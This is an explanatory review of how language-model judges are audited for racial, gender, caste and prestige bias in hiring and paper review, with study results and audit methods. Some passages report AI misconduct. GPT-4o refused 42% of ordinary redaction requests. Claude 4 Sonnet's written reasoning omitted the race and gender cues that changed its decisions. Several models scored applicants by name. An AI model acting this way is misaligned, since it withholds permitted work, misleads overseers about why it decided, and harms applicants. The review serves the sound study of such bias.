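*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that such instability may not cancel out on average. The judges in the study label bias in text rather than rate the text's author. Each item describes an ambiguous situation and asks a question about it. In one example, two employees work a double shift, one of them is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. A language model's response may name one of the two people or decline to choose, and the judge has to say which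 person, if either, the response supports.

The researchers combined 42 such questions with 91 pairs of names to get 3,822 responses. They then added typos, informal spelling or missing punctuation, and compared each judge's decision on the altered text with its decision on the clean text. The results below are for typos in about 30% of words, a level they consider close to real user writing.

| Judge | Decisions that changed | From "neither" to one person | From one person to "neither" |
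|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |

(The first column also includes switches from one person to the other.)

Llama began with about 2,110 neutral decisions and 1,710 that named a person. Typos turned 11% of the neutral decisions into a choice of person, but only 0.1% of the choices into neutral decisions. For GPT-5.4, the strongest judge, 30 decisions changed in one direction and 24 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

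With all three kinds of noise together, Llama moved away from neutral more often than towards it on 41 of the 42 questions, and equally often in both directions on the other. The result therefore did not come from a few odd questions.

Ryu and colleagues call a move away from neutral "fabricated" bias, but they did not check whether the judge chose the person a stereotype would suggest. For questions about disability, a name doesn't reveal who that is. The typos also corrupted the names, so the weaker judges may partly have been guessing which person a misspelled name referred to. The study is good evidence that meaningless edits can push some judges in one direction, but not that judges are prejudiced against people who make typos.

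The most useful noise floor in a correspondence audit comes from edits of the same kind as the cue. An auditor can split the white names at random into two false groups and calculate the gap between them. Vohra and Ravikiran included such comparisons to estimate how often their design would find a difference between false groups. If the false groups differ by as much as the real ones, the audit has not shown a reaction to race.

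### Positive controls

A judge that ignores the content of applications and gives each one a 4 will show no racial gap and no noise. The audit therefore needs a positive control, a difference that the evaluator ought to detect. *Fairness Is Not Enough* shows that several models that had looked relatively unbiased could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience.

*Minimal But Conditional*, a July 2026 preprint, designs its audit of three models to address this problem. It first confirms that the models respond to real differences in candidates' quality. It then tries to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, making the prompt more casual and adding the kind of "culture fit" language employers use. Racial and gender bias remained very small. This is more convincing than a single null result because the models could tell candidates apart and the researchers looked for bias where it was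 most likely to appear.

Changing the quality of the documents tests whether the model reads them. To test whether the statistical analysis can find a gap, an auditor can add an artificial one to the results. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their triage rankings. When they added a gap of 0.50, their analysis recovered 0.48, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.62. When they added 0.10, it recovered 0.08, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.22, which includes zero. The method could therefore reliably find large gaps, but not ones as small as those in dispute.

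Neither control shows that the model detected the cue, so the audit also needs a manipulation check. A judge that can tell a surgeon from a school leaver may still miss an effect as small as that of a name, so it is better for the positive control to include some slight differences in quality.

### Judges that choose the better of two answers

When a judge compares two answers, its choice can depend on their quality, the identity attached to each, and the order in which they appear. Judges often favour the answer in a particular position, first or second, regardless of content. This position bias can easily be larger than the effect under study.

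In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, applicants gained 0.11 rank positions from being listed first. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, about twice the largest demographic effect they measured on the same rankings (0.049), though the difference could be chance.

An auditor can separate the three influences by showing each pair of answers in four ways. A and B are two answers to the same question, and X and Y are two identity labels, such as "written by Emily" and "written by Lakisha". The percentages are invented.

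| Shown first | Shown second | Judge picks A |
|---|---|---|
| A, labelled X | B, labelled Y | 80% |
| A, labelled Y | B, labelled X | 70% |
| B, labelled X | A, labelled Y | 40% |
| B, labelled Y | A, labelled X | 50% |

Answer A carries label X in the first and last rows, where it wins 80% and 50% of the time, an average of 65%. It carries label Y in the other two rows, where it averages 55%. Having label X instead of Y therefore raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Each average includes one case where A comes first and one where it comes second, so the effect of position cancels out. The effect of quality also cancels out, because both averages compare the same two answers.

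The same four numbers give the other effects. A wins 75% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, so coming first raises its win rate by 30 points. Over all four rows, A wins 60% of the time, which means the judge prefers A to B once label and position are balanced.

With fewer presentations, the auditor can't separate these effects. If the auditor always puts label X first, only the first and third rows remain. The answer with label X wins 80% of the time in one and 60% in the other, an average of 70%, against 30% for label Y. Position accounts for 30 points of this apparent 40-point preference for X. If the auditor reverses the order but never swaps the labels, only the first and last rows remain. A wins 65% of the time, but the auditor can't tell how much of that is due to its label.

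Writing P₁ to P₄ for the four percentages from top to bottom, the label effect for one pair of answers is

L = [(P₁ + P₄) − (P₂ + P₃)] / 2.

The auditor calculates L for every pair, averages the results, and bases the standard error on how much L varies between pairs. The four judgments of a pair count together as one observation. Comparing P₁ − P₂ (the label effect when A comes first) with P₄ − P₃ (the label effect when A comes second) shows whether the effect depends on position. Both are 10 points here. If they differ, the auditor should report both.

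A judge with no randomness always picks the same winner for a given presentation, so each P is 0 or 100%. A judge that picks the first answer all four times is following position, one that always picks A is following quality, and one that always picks the answer labeled X is following the label. If A is clearly better, it may win all four times and hide a weak preference for label X, so most of the pairs should be close in quality.

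Where the model's developer makes its probabilities available, they avoid part of this problem. Gao and Kreiss found that counting a model's chosen pronouns often exaggerated small shifts in the underlying probabilities. When those probabilities are close to 0 or 100%, it is better to average the log odds, ln[P/(1 − P)], than the percentages. The formula that links reward scores to preferences extends naturally to this case:

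ln[P/(1 − P)] = (r_A − r_B) ± position effect ± label effect,

with a plus sign when position or label favours A and a minus sign when it favours B.

The labels should also be equally long and detailed. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers among the known biases of LLM judges. Describing one author at greater length than the other could trigger this bias, and swapping the labels would not remove it, because the extra length moves with the label.

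Allowing the judge to declare a tie can determine whether an audit finds a disparity. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine open models compare résumés containing ethnic or cultural cues with versions that omitted the section containing those cues, showing each pair in both orders. When ties were allowed, seven of the models returned them at least 94% of the time. When the prompt forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever candidate came first, and the ratio of selection rates to those of the Anglo résumés was 0.39, far below the four-fifths warning line. The disparity disappeared when ties were allowed.

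Chen and Xiao conclude that the forced choices produced the disparity. Résumés with a neutral extra section also did better than those with any of the ethnic cues, including Anglo, and they attribute this to a preference for complete documents. But when a system must always pick a winner, the way it breaks ties will affect real people. An audit of such a system should also forbid ties, show each pair in both orders, and describe the result as a preference between nearly equal candidates.

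### Showing that a bias is too small to matter

Audits of recent models often find no statistically significant gap, but like the arrest audit of 300 employers, they may be too imprecise to detect one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) raises the same objection to claims that shrinking a model leaves its accuracy unchanged.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first chooses a margin ε, the smallest gap that would matter, and starts from the assumption that the true gap is at least that large in one direction or the other. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), rejects this assumption if the estimated gap ĝ satisfies both

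(ĝ + ε) / SE > 1.645 and (ĝ − ε) / SE < −1.645.

The first test rules out a gap of −ε or below, and the second rules out a gap of +ε or above, each at the 5% level. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −ε and +ε.

Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point and an audit estimates a gap of 0.5 points. With a standard error of 0.5, the 90% interval runs from −0.3 to 1.3. The gap is not significant, but the auditor can't claim equivalence because a gap above 1 point is still plausible. With a standard error of 0.15, the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.75, and the auditor has equally good evidence that the model is biased and that the bias is below the margin.

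Vohra and Ravikiran set their margins at the gaps Lukk had published, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. In hiring, they could rule out a Black–white difference larger than 0.084 rating points and a ranking penalty larger than 0.052 positions, so both results fell within the margins. They disclose that they collected extra data for the ranking result after seeing the first estimate. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking gaps they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so they could have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's.

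The conclusion depends heavily on the margin. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) uses a margin of 0.30 points on a 5-point scale to show that people saw edited texts as equal in quality to the originals. That may be reasonable for its purpose, but in an audit of racial bias it would allow gaps three times as large as the one Lukk found for Black claimants. *Relative Bias* (2025) derives its margin from how much a set of baseline models differ from one another. This can identify an unusual model but would miss a bias that all the models share.

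Choosing the margin by its consequences makes more sense. With a 1-percentage-point gap in a screening tool, 10 of every 1,000 applicants from one group lose an interview they would have had under another name. If that is the largest acceptable loss, and 6% of matched pairs are discordant, an audit needs about 5,100 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence when the true gap is zero. A margin of half a point raises the number to about 20,600.

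## What have audits of language models in hiring found?

Recent audits mostly find small gaps that favour women and Black applicants, or no gap distinguishable from chance. Results from 2023 and 2024 were more mixed, and several showed models favouring white or male names. Few of the gaps exceed three percentage points, which is about the size of the gaps found among American employers. But in one set of experiments, adding a demanding hiring rule and details about the company produced gaps of up to 12 points.

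### The first audits

The earliest studies disagreed about which groups the models favoured. Alex Tamkin and colleagues (2023) varied people's demographic details across 70 kinds of decision, such as hiring and lending. Gaebler and colleagues describe the resulting gaps as similar to their own, which favoured women and minorities. Akshaj Veldanda and colleagues (2023) put different names on real résumés. Gao and colleagues credit this study with finding no detectable racial or gender bias, but Gaebler and colleagues list it among those that found gaps in the opposite direction to their own. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks report in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that telling the model to ignore demographics removed most of the bias in both early studies.

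Other early results were less favourable to minorities. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko asked models for advice about named people, using 42 prompt templates, and Black women's names received the least favourable answers. *The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) audited GPT for race and gender biases in hiring, and Roy and colleagues count it among the audits that found disparities.

The most widely quoted figure comes from Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024), who tested text-embedding models rather than chat models. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, so that documents with similar content get similar lists. A screening system can then rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job description. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that in Wilson and Caliskan's tests,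 White-associated names were favored in 85% of comparisons and Black men fared worst. The 85% is a share of comparisons, so it does not show how many applicants would lose an interview. It is also weak evidence about chat models, because an embedding model only measures similarity and does not answer questions about whom to hire.

A model can also favour a group on one question and disfavour it on another, so an audit of hiring decisions alone can miss a pay gap. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models of that period on 120 real résumés, using separate queries to ask how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire the person and what salary to offer. On average, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. Yet most of them offered women less money, though the difference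 was under 3 cents on the dollar across all industries combined.

### Real applications for teaching jobs

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, used complete applications submitted to a Texas school district. They obtained 1,373 applications through a public records request and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded video interview. Two-thirds of these applicants were women; 45% were Black, 39% white and 10% Hispanic.

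The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, for a total of 6,408 versions. They asked 11 models to read the résumé, interview transcript and job description. Each model then wrote a paragraph about the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, rated the applicant's professionalism, experience and fit from 1 to 5, and finally rated whether the district should hire the person.

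The models rated women slightly higher than men and generally rated Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants slightly higher than white ones. Gaebler and colleagues calculated that if the district hired everyone whose rating reached a given cutoff, the groups' hiring rates would differ by a few percentage points, with the largest gaps at the highest cutoffs.

The main uncertainty is how far these gaps apply elsewhere. All the applications were for teaching jobs in one district, and the newest model tested dates from July 2024.

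### Why removing names hardly changed the impact ratios

The adverse impact ratios for the original 801 applicants look much worse than the audit's results. They vary widely from model to model, and nearly every model breaks the four-fifths rule at some cutoff. Claude Instant gave no minority applicant a 5, so its ratio at the highest cutoff is zero. Much of the variation comes from how strict each model is, because when a model gives very few top ratings, a handful of applicants can determine the ratio.

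Gaebler and colleagues then removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the applications and had GPT-3.5 rate them again. The ratios hardly changed, as expected from the audit. Switching the name and pronouns had moved hiring rates by only a few points, so deleting them can't close a much larger gap between groups.

The rest of the gap must come from other parts of the applications. Applicants from different groups may have had different qualifications, or the models may have reacted to less obvious signs of race and gender left in the text, such as a job that mostly women do or a recognisable dialect in the interview. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study of nine open-weight models (which anyone can download) in which the prose of résumés without names still revealed demographic identity.

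The data can't separate these two explanations. The ratios also contain some measurement error, because applicants had not reported their race and a researcher judged it from the interview videos. A second person judged the race of 50 of the applicants and agreed with the researcher on 90% of them.

### Fourteen models and a single prompt

Gao and colleagues compared a wider range of models, using real entry-level vacancies at large American companies. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed in whether the name was Black or white, and 13 of the 14 models also judged 48,048 pairs that differed in whether the name was a man's or a woman's. In the table, a positive gap favours white or male names. Gaps in parentheses are not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

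| Model | Share accepted in the race test | White minus Black, points | Men minus women, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | (−0.37) | (−0.03) |
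| GPT-OSS-120B | 13% | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | (−0.40) | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | (−0.18) |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, is the only model that significantly favoured white or male names. Seven of the 13 later models favoured Black names, and the other six had no clear racial gap. Nine of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap in the table, at 5.8 points. It accepted about a quarter of applicants, so it accepted roughly 22% of the men and 28% of the women.

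Names can affect decisions about individual applicants even when the average gap is small. GPT-OSS-120B gave different answers to the two members of 2,803 pairs, or nearly 12% of all pairs. It favoured the white name in 1,382 of these and the Black name in 1,421. Gao and colleagues did not compare one white name with another, so it is unclear how many of these differences were related to race. Oddly, the model accepted 13% of applicants in the race test but 45% in the gender test, even though the prompt was the same.

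Gao and colleagues interpret the results as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5. In the Texas audit, GPT-3.5 rated women and minority applicants higher than men and white applicants, with gaps about average for the models tested. The two teams may have used different versions, since Gaebler and colleagues used one from January 2024 and Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023. But their tasks also differed greatly. If the same model favours white names on one task and minority names on another, the contrast with later models may not reflect a change between generations.

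The researchers also argue that models that favour Black names tend to favour women too, which would suggest a common cause. Across the 13 models with both results, the correlation between the racial and gender gaps is only about 0.3. Without GPT-3.5-turbo it is slightly below zero, so the results from the later models don't support the argument.

The experiment used one prompt, and the model had to answer it with a single word, "yes" or "no". The researchers turned off the GPT-5 models' hidden reasoning. The job posting in the prompt included only the company, job title, location and date, and did not describe the work or its requirements. An employer would probably supply more information and might let the model reason before deciding, and either change can affect the gap.

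### Adding a real company and a stricter rule

Karvonen and Marks tested prompts that look more like ones an employer would write. They took 111 real résumés for information technology jobs and varied the names to signal race and gender. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate, in one of four wordings, and they averaged the results over all four. With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero.

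The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all came to favour Black candidates when given details about Meta. The models' gaps depended on the answer format and how selective the employer was.

| Prompt given to the three commercial models | Racial gap in interview rates |
|---|---|
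| Simple prompt, yes or no | Near zero |
| Meta's details, yes or no | 6 to 9 points in favour of Black candidates |
| Meta's details, reasoning before the answer | None measurable |
| Meta's details, reasoning, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% | The gap in favour of Black candidates returns |

(For the last row, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the newer model rejected almost everyone.)

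Among the open-weight models, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew the most, from 2 points to 11. The largest average gap in any setting was 12 points, though some combinations of model, company and anti-bias wording produced gaps of up to 15. Every gap that emerged favoured Black over white candidates or women over men, and the gender gaps were generally smaller.

The cause is unclear. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, so they deleted phrases such as "people from all backgrounds". The gaps stayed about the same size. Every prompt also contained an anti-bias instruction, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the company details alone would have had this effect. The "top 10%" rule raises the threshold for acceptance, which can widen a gap by itself. The Texas audit also found its largest gaps at the highest cutoffs.

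An employer would not have detected the bias by reading the models' explanations. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The researchers examined its reasoning for the 63 résumés on which the decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and none of it mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and signalled race through a college instead. They added a line saying the candidate was active in an alumni technology network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or one with mostly white students (Georgetown or Emory). When the prompt included details about Meta, open-weight models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges.

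The colleges also differ in reputation, and Morehouse is a men's college. The best evidence that the models were inferring race is that the gap between colleges also shrank when the researchers adjusted the models' internal workings, using an adjustment derived from examples with stated race and gender. Deleting names would not protect applicants from this kind of bias.

These experiments are closer to real hiring than a bare yes-or-no question, but they still lack a detailed job description. They show that a null result under a simple prompt may not hold in actual use, but an employer can't use them to predict how large the gap will be under a different prompt.

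### Women's names in other countries and formats

Audits have found a preference for women more consistently than any racial preference. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by David Rozado on 22 models and 70 professions, in which nearly all the models favoured women. It also cites JobFair, a test based on real résumés, in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry.

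Hoffstedde and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds in Japan, where women hold only about 11% of management positions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 convert 60 American résumés from JobFair to the standard Japanese format. They then paired 12 common female first names with 12 male ones, all with the surname Sato. Five models rated the candidates in Japanese for jobs as a finance manager, secretary, doctor or nurse.

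On average, the models rated women 0.16 points higher than men on a 10-point scale, and 0.14 points higher for fit with Japanese workplace culture. GPT-4o showed the strongest preference, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant gap under the original prompt, although the abstract attributes the bias to all five models.

Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender reduced the average gap only from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. Llama's gap became statistically significant with this instruction. The researchers tried only one wording, so a different instruction might work better.

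Replacing the names with a placeholder removed almost the whole gap among the models that the researchers could test. The name was the only difference between the two versions, so removing it made them identical, and any remaining gap could only be noise. Hoffstedde and colleagues nevertheless take the result as evidence that the models learn the candidate's gender from the name. Real résumés often contain other clues to gender, and this experiment doesn't show how the models would react to them. Automatic redaction also has a practical problem, because GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder.

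An average preference for women can also hide a disadvantage for some men. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and other models on more than 360,000 randomised résumés. According to *Fairness Is Not Enough*, several models scored women higher but Black men lower. Karvonen and Marks put these biases at only 1 to 2%. Gao and colleagues do not report their racial gap separately for men and women, so we can't tell from their results whether newer models do the same.

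### Audits that found little or no bias

*Minimal But Conditional* tried to provoke bias and found very small racial and gender gaps. The only other consistent preference was for candidates who appeared more experienced, and most of it came from how the researchers had built the résumés. The one open-weight model also reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status. These results are hard to reconcile with the large gaps that Karvonen and Marks produced with descriptions of company culture. The two studies used different models and prompts, and nobody has yet tried both sets of prompts on the same models.

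Vohra and Ravikiran also found little. None of the 36 comparisons they had announced in advance was statistically significant after correction.

In November 2026, Roy and colleagues reported no significant caste gap in four recent open-weight models after testing each résumé with 80 Indian names. Earlier evidence is mixed. They cite one study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, and another that changed the names in Indian interview transcripts and found no significant effect.

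They also tested 400 first names associated with white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian men and women. They compared all 45 pairs of these ten groups on the full résumé and on a version without three required qualifications. MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B showed no significant differences, while Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29.

Nemotron gave one orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 out of 100 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Both scores are above 56, the cutoff that best matched Nemotron's own shortlisting decisions. An employer who used that cutoff would have advanced both groups, but one who interviewed only the highest-scoring applicants might not have.

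The same four models reproduced strong stereotypes when Roy and colleagues asked them to invent names for people in various jobs. Almost none of the orthopaedic surgeons were women, while more than 90% of the obstetricians were. Only 8% to 11% of the invented people had surnames from the protected castes and tribes, which make up about 29% of India's population. A model can therefore produce stereotyped names for a job without scoring real candidates according to the same stereotypes.

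### Why the results disagree

Differences between models explain only part of the disagreement, because the same model often gives different results in different audits. The table compares Gao and colleagues' results with those of other teams.

| Model and cue | One-word screening for entry-level jobs | Another audit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, race and gender | Favours white and male names | Favours minority and female names in ratings of teaching applications |
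| Gemini 2.5 Flash, race | No clear gap | Favours Black names by 6 to 9 points with Meta's details |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, gender | No clear gap | Favours women in Japanese ratings |
| Llama 3.3 70B, gender | Favours women by 0.5 points | No significant gap in Japanese ratings |
| GPT-OSS-120B, race | No clear gap | No significant gap in scores out of 100 |

The audits differ in several ways at once, including the job, the language, the amount of information about the candidate and the form of the answer. The table therefore shows that a model's bias depends on the task, but not which of these differences matters most. Karvonen and Marks provide better evidence of this because they changed one part of the prompt at a time.

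The wording of the job advertisement may also affect how models rate candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested six small open-weight models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and stated the candidate's gender or race outright instead of implying it with a name. The models rated how strongly they would recommend a job to the candidate. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the recommendations for women, while more cooperative language partly reversed the effect. Advertisements that asked for a "seamless cultural fit" or a "polished professional style" lowered the scores of candidates who were not white.

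These findings contradict the recent pattern, but they come from an unusual test. In the gender experiment, the job titles changed along with the wording, from posts such as regional director to ones such as patient care coordinator. The racial experiment avoided this problem by keeping the job titles the same. But the models were judging whether the job suited the candidate, so a low score for a Black candidate might reflect a guess that the company would be unwelcoming rather than a low opinion of the candidate. Such scores would still harm the candidate if a job site used them to decide which vacancies to show.

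### Did post-training cause the reversal?

Several teams suspect that newer models favour women and minorities because of post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. Developers often train models to avoid discriminatory answers, and this might push them too far in the other direction. Gaebler and colleagues hypothesise that this explains their own results, and Gao and colleagues suggest that it explains the change since 2023. Gerszberg and colleagues similarly speculate that models overcompensate when a question risks a biased answer.

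The evidence fits this explanation only loosely. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the small Llama model favoured Black names by 3 points and the larger one showed no clear gap, although the same company released both within a few months. Hoffstedde and colleagues found stronger preferences for women in three commercial American models than in DeepSeek-V3 or Llama, but those models also differ in size, training text and many other ways. GPT-3.5-turbo also went through post-training, so having had it can't explain why that model differs from later ones.

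A direct test would compare the same model before and after post-training, using the same résumés. None of these teams ran one. A more informative test would train several copies of one model, some with examples about discrimination and some without, and then audit each copy. Without such an experiment, changes in the training text or in how models interpret a particular prompt remain possible explanations.

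The direction of the bias may also change again. Gao and colleagues suggest that models may be moving towards neutrality as training methods improve. In their audit, GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on race or gender. However, GLM-5.1, the newest model they tested, from April 2026, favoured Black names by 1.6 points, more than most of its predecessors.

### Studies by companies that sell hiring software

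Some of the research comes from companies with a commercial interest in the result. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) work for Eightfold.ai, which sells hiring software. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, they compared the company's Match Score product with nine general-purpose models on about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs. They report that Match Score was more accurate and fairer, and they warn employers against using off-the-shelf models without extensive safeguards.

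This study was not a correspondence audit, because the researchers hid the candidates' names and other personal details from every model. They then computed adverse impact ratios from the candidates' reported race and gender. Match Score's lowest racial ratio was 0.957, while the best result among the general-purpose models was 0.809. These ratios can't show how any of the models would react to a name.

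The headline ratios also compare only the highest- and lowest-scoring groups. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.774 comes from selecting 76.6% of Asian candidates and 59.3% of Native American and Alaska Native candidates. It selected 68.5% of white candidates and 65.9% of Black candidates, a ratio of 0.96, so the 0.774 figure does not measure bias against Black candidates.

The claim about accuracy should also be read with caution. Anzenberg and colleagues counted a candidate as successful if the employer interviewed them, made them an offer or hired them. A model trained on past hiring decisions has an advantage in predicting such outcomes. If recruiters saw the Match Score when choosing whom to interview, its accuracy would also partly reflect its influence on their choices.

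*Fairness Is Not Enough* describes another company-affiliated study, which covered 60 custom-built models that had assessed about 400,000 candidates for 26 employers. The ratio was 0.93 between Black and white candidates and 0.98 between women and men. Kitahara and Yamaguchi work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, though their experiment doesn't compare the six models with a Recruit product. These connections don't make the results wrong, but independent researchers should repeat the comparisons before employers use them to choose a product.

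Independent evidence about commercial products would also help settle legal disputes. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Audits that test general-purpose models with researchers' own prompts can't show how Workday's software treated those applicants.

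Recruiters who make the final decision may not correct for a tool's bias. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated AI systems that were racially biased. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the system's recommendations up to 90% of the time.

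## Do AI judges favour authors from prestigious institutions?

Three audits have found that language models reviewing research papers tend to rate the same paper higher when its author works at a famous university, though the effect is usually small. Human reviewers also respond to an author's status. Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) invited 3,300 researchers to review a finance manuscript that a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known colleague. Of the reviewers who saw the laureate's name on the manuscript, 22.6% recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% of those who saw no name and 65.4% of those who saw the colleague's.

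### Ten papers and four universities

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited one model, GPT-4o-mini. They took ten papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, each from a different field, and attributed each to a single invented author. They varied the author's name, using 40 names, and the author's university, using four: Harvard, Stanford, and a less prestigious public university in each one's state (Bridgewater State in Massachusetts and California State University, Stanislaus). The model judged every combination of paper, name and university 50 times under each of five prompts. Including 500 anonymous trials per prompt, the audit produced 402,500 responses.

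In two of the five prompts, the model played a journal editor who scored the paper from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it without review. In the other three, it played a specialist reviewer who scored the paper, wrote comments and recommended whether to reject it. The model never refused, so missing answers can't explain the results.

A low-prestige affiliation lowered the editor's score by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%, or about 0.8 and 0.4 points out of 100, given average scores of 82 and 72. It also raised the reviewer's rate of rejection recommendations by 0.5 percentage points, from an average of 6.7%, but had no clear effect on the editor's rejections.

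The average effects of gender and race on the scores were 0.3% or less. The estimated effect of Black names on the reviewer's rejections was about 0.5 points, as large as the effect of prestige, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Howell and colleagues applied Holm's correction for multiple tests to the results for separate fields and subgroups.

| Result | After Holm correction |
|---|---|
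| Lower editor scores for low-prestige universities in the physical (−0.5%), biological (−1.1%) and social sciences (−1.7%) | Significant |
| Lower reviewer scores for low-prestige universities in the physical sciences (−0.5%) | Significant |
| Lower reviewer scores for low-prestige universities in the biological (−1.1%) and social sciences (−0.1%) | Not significant |
| More rejections for low-prestige universities in any single field | Not significant, even before correction |
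| In the social sciences, lower editor scores for women (−0.5%) and lower reviewer scores for Black authors (−0.2%) | Significant |
| Larger effect of prestige on women than on men, in reviewer scores (0.6%) and rejections (1.6 points) | Significant |

The overall effect of prestige on rejections has a p-value of 0.045, so it would fail a correction for the five outcomes alone.

A prestigious affiliation helped women more than men. The reviewer recommended rejecting women's papers 0.6 points more often than men's at the low-prestige universities, but 1.0 points less often at Harvard and Stanford. Only the 1.6-point difference between these gaps remains significant after correction, so the rejection data don't establish that women at the low-prestige universities did worse than the men there.

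The abstract leads with a different result. Showing the author's details cut the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, or roughly a quarter. The evidence for this effect is weaker than it looks, because the comparison depends on only 500 anonymous trials. About 41 of them ended in rejection, compared with about 34 expected at the rate for named authors. The published standard error is small, but it reflects variation between author names, and the anonymous trials had no names.

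### How far the result extends

The design can show that GPT-4o-mini scored these ten papers lower under two universities than under two others, but a conclusion about prestige in general requires more universities. The formula given earlier for names implies that, with two universities per group, the standard error cannot fall below the standard deviation between universities of similar prestige. The published standard error for the editor's score, 0.04%, does not include this variation. Harvard and Stanford also appear far more often in ordinary text than the other two, so the model may partly be responding to familiarity. Including an excellent but little-known research institute would help separate familiarity from prestige.

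The choice of papers also limits the study, because a selective journal had already published all ten and few were close to rejection. The effect on rejections was 1.6 points for the three biology papers and close to zero in the other fields. Howell and colleagues expect a larger effect on weaker, unpublished papers, which is plausible, but they didn't test any.

After the researchers removed the authors' names, GPT-4o-mini could still identify who wrote six of the ten papers. It had no internet access, and the journal had published the papers after the model's training data ended, but preprints and news coverage had circulated earlier. The researchers then altered the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer name the authors. Any remaining recognition can't have created the prestige gap, because the researchers paired each altered text with every university. It could have made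 the gap smaller if the model gave less weight to a listed author who didn't match the one it recognised.

### Economics papers

*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B and LLaMA 3.3 70B. The models first rated 1,220 anonymised papers, including 120 that AI had written. All four gave higher ratings to papers from higher-ranked journals. This is a positive control, although journal rank is an imperfect measure of a paper's quality.

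The bias experiment used 330 of the papers. Each appeared in 27 versions: one was anonymous, six each named a different university, and 20 each named a different author. Ten of the authors were leading economists, and the other ten had randomly generated names. The models rated each version on a six-point scale from definite rejection to acceptance without changes.

All four models rated papers from MIT and Harvard higher than anonymous versions of the same papers. Gemma also rated papers from universities in Singapore, Thailand and South Africa lower than the anonymous versions.

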